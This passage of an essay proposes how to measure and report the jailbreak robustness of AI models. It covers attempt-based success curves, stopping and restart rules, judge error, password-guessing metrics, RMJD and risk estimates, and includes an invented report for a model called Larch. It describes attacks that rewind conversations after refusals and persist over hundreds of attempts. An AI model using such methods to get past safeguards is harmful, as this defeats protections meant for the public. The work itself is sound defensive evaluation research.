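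The tester should release a record with one line per request, because a curve doesn't show which requests the attack succeeded on. Each line should give an anonymous label, the area of harm, the number of attempts and whether the search succeeded. Readers can calculate almost any other measure from this record. To separate hard requests from unlucky searches, the tester should also repeat the whole search several times, with new random seeds, on a random sample of requests.

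The stopping rule matters because an interrupted test finds fewer successes. The security vendor 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. But it lost access to Fable 5 partway through testing and calls the 11 a minimum, so the shorter test may explain part of the drop. A report should give the limit on each search, the number of searches that reached it, and the number that stopped for some other reason.

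Restart rules can change a result as much as the limit does. SC Media describes an automated test in which an attacker had 400 turns to get help with a cyberattack and could rewind the conversation after any refusal. The attack succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Without rewinding, earlier refusals would have stayed in the conversation, and the rates might have been lower. The report should state these rules and the share of the budget each attack in the portfolio received. The tester should choose these settings on separate requests, because tuning them on the test requests makes the attack look more efficient than it is.

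The report should give both kinds of error for the judge and the number of responses that people checked. Talokar and colleagues had people check 260 verdicts on whether the target had completed a phase of the plan. The judge's precision (the share of its "completed" verdicts that were right) was 99%, and its recall (the share of real completions it found) was 94%. Precision depends on how many real completions the sample contains, so a report should also give the rate of false successes per failed attempt.

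A robustness report should state attack costs in attempts first, and list the computation and money per attempt separately so that readers can update them when prices change. For human attackers, it should also give the hours spent. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. Readers can use the two figures to convert attempts into time, at about 100 attempts an hour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the money an attacker would need for a reliable jailbreak, which is easier for most readers to interpret but goes out of date sooner.

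### Measures that summarise the curve

Most readers will also want a few summary numbers, and the most direct are the budgets, in attempts per request, needed to break 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% of requests. For the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, these are 1, 2, 18 and about 1,170 attempts. Unlike an average, these budgets can't be distorted by a few nearly unbreakable requests. If a test stops at 1,000 attempts per request before 90% of requests have broken, the tester can report the 90% budget as "more than 1,000 attempts".

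Password researchers adopted similar measures for the same reason. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* analysed almost 70 million Yahoo passwords and compared ways to measure how hard passwords are to guess. The average number of guesses was useless. In an earlier leak of 32 million passwords from the company RockYou, just over 20 users appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Guessing one takes about $2^{127}$ tries, and these users made up more than one in $2^{21}$ of all users, so they alone raised the average to at least $2^{106}$ guesses.

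Bonneau instead recommends measures for an attacker who gives up on the hardest accounts. Let $p_i$ be the probability that guess $i$ is the correct one, with the attacker trying the likeliest passwords first. Then

$$\lambda_\beta=\sum_{i=1}^{\beta}p_i,\qquad \mu_\alpha=\min\{j:\lambda_j\ge\alpha\},\qquad G_\alpha=(1-\lambda_{\mu_\alpha})\,\mu_\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{\mu_\alpha}i\,p_i .$$

Three measures of password guessing also apply to attacks on AI models. The first is the success rate with $\beta$ guesses per account, which corresponds to ASR@$\beta$. The second, $\mu_\alpha$, is the number of guesses per account needed to break a share $\alpha$ of accounts. The third, $G_\alpha$, is the average number of guesses the attacker makes per account, which is below the limit of $\mu_\alpha$ because many searches succeed early. For an attack on an AI model, $G_\alpha$ is $E[\min(T,\mu_\alpha)]$,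 where $T$ is the number of attempts needed to succeed.

In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, an attacker who makes up to 18 attempts per request breaks half the requests, using about 12 attempts per request on average, or 24 per broken request. Breaking 90% takes about 190 attempts per request on average, or 211 per broken request. These averages are finite even though the mean time-to-success is infinite.

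Bonneau warns against relying on any single value of $\alpha$. Ten guesses per account would break about 1% of accounts. If every guess were equally likely to work, about 500 guesses per account would break half of them. Bonneau estimates that breaking half would actually take about half a million guesses per account, roughly as many as for random 20-bit strings.

The analogy with passwords has a limit. Bonneau's attacker knows exactly how common each password is and guesses in the best possible order, so the results hold for any attacker who has to guess. No one knows the best order of attacks on an AI model, so a measured budget describes only the attacks in the test.

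Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), which Talokar and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds up the success curve instead of picking points on it:

$$\text{RMJD}(S_{\max})=\sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}}\big(1-S(s)\big).$$

In their study, $s$ counts attack plans and $S_{\max}$ is 10. A request that breaks on the first plan adds 10 to the total, one that breaks on the tenth adds 1, and one that never breaks adds 0. RMJD is the average over requests, and the table shows it for three invented models.

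| Model | Broken after 1 plan | Broken after 10 plans | RMJD(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every success comes on the first plan | 60% | 60% | 6.0 |
| B: each plan breaks another 6% | 6% | 60% | 3.3 |
| C: every success comes on the first plan | 33% | 33% | 3.3 |

RMJD distinguishes A from B, which have the same final success rate. But it can't distinguish B from C, even though a persistent attacker would break almost twice as many requests on B. RMJD also depends on the maximum number of plans, so values for limits of 10 and 20 plans aren't comparable.

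A more general approach comes from research on solvers. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) compares two solvers on 100 problems. One solves 99 problems in a second each and is still working on the last after ten days. The other spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Almost everyone would prefer the first, yet its average running time could be longer, because its last problem might take a century to solve.

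There is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet six conditions should rank solvers by expected utility, $E[u(T)]$, where $T$ is the time a solver takes and $u(t)$ is the value of getting a solution at time $t$. Utility never rises with time, and it is zero once the user has given up. For an attacker who cares only about succeeding before the budget runs out, $u(t)$ is the probability that the budget covers at least $t$ attempts.

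| What the reader knows about the attacker's budget | $u(t)$ | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $N$ attempts | 1 up to $N$, then 0 | ASR@N |
| Anything from 1 to $L$ attempts, all equally likely | $(L+1-t)/L$ up to $L$, then 0 | RMJD($L$) divided by $L$ |
| Only the average, $\kappa$ attempts | $e^{-t/\kappa}$ | $E[e^{-T/\kappa}]$ |

RMJD is therefore effectively a success rate. With a limit of ten plans, a value of 3.3 means that an attacker whose budget is picked at random from one to ten plans succeeds 33% of the time.

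Heavy tails hardly affect these scores, since very late successes have almost no utility. Suppose the attacker's average budget is 100 attempts. A theorem of Graham and colleagues implies that 666 independent searches, each limited to 300 attempts, are enough to estimate the score to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the mean time-to-success is infinite.

The choice of utility function can still change the ranking. When Graham and colleagues rescored one track of a 2021 solver competition, each function they tried gave a different top three. Testers can't know which attacker each reader is concerned about, which is another reason to publish the record for each request.

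### A complete report

Suppose the developer of Larch, an invented model, announces that the model "blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts". A full report on Larch could look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Larch, version of 1 March; filters on, account bans off |
| Requests | 200, written by outside experts, 50 in each of four areas |
| Success | A person confirms that the response would substantially help with the request |
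| Attacks | Text alteration, rewriting and a multi-turn attack take turns; each message counts as one attempt; restart schedule chosen on 50 other requests |
| Stopping rule | First confirmed success or 1,000 attempts; 121 searches succeeded and 79 reached the limit |
| Success rate (95% interval) | 1 attempt: 1% (0.3–3.6%); 10: 8% (5–13%); 100: 33.5% (27–40%); 1,000: 60.5% (54–67%) |
| Budget to break 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% of requests | 1, 13, 366 and more than 1,000 attempts per request |
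| 95% interval for the 50% budget | 210 to 680 attempts |
| RMJD(1,000) | 496, or an average success rate of 50% over all budgets up to 1,000 |
| Broken by area | Weapons 14 of 50, cybercrime 29, fraud 37, harassment 41 |
| Repeated searches | Ten on each of 20 random requests: 8 requests broke every time, 8 sometimes and 4 never |
| Judge | People rejected 38 of 159 reported successes, and those searches continued; they found no missed success among 3,000 responses the judge had marked as failures |
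| Cost per attempt | 5 cents, including two seconds on one graphics processor |
| Average cost per request | 504 attempts, or $25 |
| Control | The same attacks broke 88% of requests on the previous version within 100 attempts |

The developer's claim is correct for a single attempt but does not predict how Larch performs under a longer attack. Larch withstood 1,000 attempts on fewer than 40% of the requests. An attacker who sets a limit of 366 attempts and accepts breaking only half the requests would spend about $23 per broken request.

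On 8 of the 20 requests that were searched repeatedly, some searches succeeded and others failed, so the result of a single search often depends on luck. A second round would probably succeed on some of the 79 requests where the first round failed. Ten searches per request are too few to show whether the running times on any one request have a heavy tail.

The judge may also have missed some successes. A check of 3,000 responses found no missed successes, but by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The judge marked about 100,000 attempts in the main test as failures, so up to 100 of them could have been successes, and the true success rates may be higher than those in the table.

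### From the report to a risk estimate

The simplest risk estimate weights the success curve by how hard attackers try. If $n$ attackers each pursue one request, a share $w_N$ of them make up to $N$ attempts, and each success does harm $D$ on average, the expected harm is

$$nD\sum_N w_N\,\text{ASR@}N .$$

Suppose 10,000 people attack Larch each year. 80% of them make at most 10 attempts, 15% make at most 100 and 5% make at most 1,000. The average success rate across the three groups is $0.8\times 8\%+0.15\times 33.5\%+0.05\times 60.5\%$, or 14.5%, so about 1,450 attackers succeed each year. A reader of the one-line claim would expect 100. The most persistent 5% of attackers account for about a fifth of the successes.

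Harm per success varies, so the calculation should treat each area separately. In Larch's case, weapons requests broke much less often than harassment requests, and an average over both would misstate the harm from each. How much a success helps the attacker also varies. When Talokar and colleagues told the attacker which tools the target could use, the share of requests that counted as broken on GPT-5.1 fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. But a second score, which measured how much of each harmful task the model completed, rose from 31.4 to 36.7. (The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain both changes.)

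Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and has proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the scale adds four scores: how much capability the jailbreak gives attackers beyond public tools, how many tasks it covers, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. The last two partly measure attack cost. A report should list the four scores separately, because a risk estimate that already includes the cost curve would count that cost twice if it used the total to measure harm.

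Some harms require a long project with many requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the risk from such projects. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. In this one, members of a red team (people paid to attack the system) try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours each person spent. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have occurred. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

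The yearly risk is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of harmful projects per year, $D$ is the harm per success, $f_T$ is the distribution of hours that people put into a project, and $p(t)$ is the chance that a project of $t$ hours succeeds. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

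Safeguards enter through $p(t)$. If a project needs $r$ requests and the attacker makes $Q$ of them per hour, the work takes $r/Q$ hours without safeguards. With them, it also takes $E(r)$ hours to get past the safeguards, so

$$p_{\text{protected}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unprotected}}(r/Q).$$

Because $E(r)$ is random, the result depends on its whole distribution. Suppose there are 40 projects a year, each success does $10 million of harm, and nobody succeeds without the model. Of the people involved, 70% put in 100 hours, 25% put in 300 and 5% put in 1,000. With an unprotected model, the chance of success is the number of hours divided by 2,000. One jailbreak is enough for a whole project, and finding one takes 500 hours on average.

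| Time to find a jailbreak | Successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprotected model) | 3.9 | $39 million |
| 500 hours for everyone | 0.5 | $5 million |
| 10 hours for 90% of people, 4,910 hours for the rest | 3.3 | $33 million |

In the second row, only the people who invest 1,000 hours have any time left for the project. In the third, the average is still 500 hours, but most people find a jailbreak almost at once. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the safeguards give.

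Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate the number of projects, the harm and the effort distribution, and a tenfold error in the number of projects throws the risk estimate off by the same factor. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable. The third row has almost seven times the risk of the second whatever the values of $a$ and $D$, though the ratio depends on how many hours people put in.

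The risk model also assumes that projects are independent, which fails once someone publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use. In one of the paper's simulations, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a jailbreak was published, because projects take time. The paper recommends that the developer keep testing after release and, within a month, either fix any problems or restrict access. Each report therefore needs a date, and it becomes obsolete when a major new jailbreak appears.

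### Objections and replies

Most of the items in the report come from logs that a tester already has, but the testing itself can be expensive. Testing Larch took about 200,000 attempts and $10,000, half of it for the repeated searches, as well as people's time. A tester could reduce the expense of the long searches by making 100 attempts on all 200 requests and then continuing to 1,000 on a random quarter of those still unbroken. For Larch, this would cut the main test from about 101,000 attempts to 37,000, but it would raise the standard error of the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 3.5 to 6 percentage points. The selection must be random, or the estimate will be biased.

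A second worry is that a detailed report gives a false sense of precision about the tail. Even with 69 million passwords, Bonneau couldn't measure the average number of guesses an attacker would need, and 42.5% of the passwords appeared only once. Estimates from an assumed distribution agreed to within about one bit (a factor of two) across sample sizes from 500,000 to the full set. But a statistical test firmly rejected that distribution, so the estimates could all be wrong in the same way even though they agreed.

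A robustness report should keep measurements and forecasts apart, because forecasts from the same data can differ widely. Larch's table gives the 90% budget only as "more than 1,000 attempts". A Beta distribution that matches its curve would put the figure at about 240,000, while a lognormal matched to the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts would put it at about 30,000. A report that includes a forecast should give both numbers and label them as extrapolations, since a single average would hide the uncertainty.

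Publishing the results could also help attackers by showing them which areas are weak and how long to persist. They can learn much of this by trying, and the success curve contains no working prompts. The restart schedule and the results for each attack are more useful to them, so the public version can describe how the tester chose the settings without giving their values. The developer can send the full record to an auditor or a government body. The think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed monthly meetings where US agencies and AI companies would review the balance between jailbreaks and defences, and a confidential version of the report would suit those meetings.

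The hardest problem is that a developer could choose weak attacks, which would make the model look far more robust than it is even if every item in the report were accurate. A control like the one in Larch's report catches attacks that don't work at all, but not attacks that work on the old version but that the developer has trained the new one to resist. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the attacks after the developer has finished training the model.

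The red team's incentives also matter. Clymer and colleagues suggest using a red team whose members hold no shares in the company and earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards, along with a public bounty that pays only for successes. The developer shouldn't train on the red team's prompts, except as part of the routine fixes that real attackers would also face. Even with these precautions, the report should present attack success rates as lower limits on what a better attacker could achieve.
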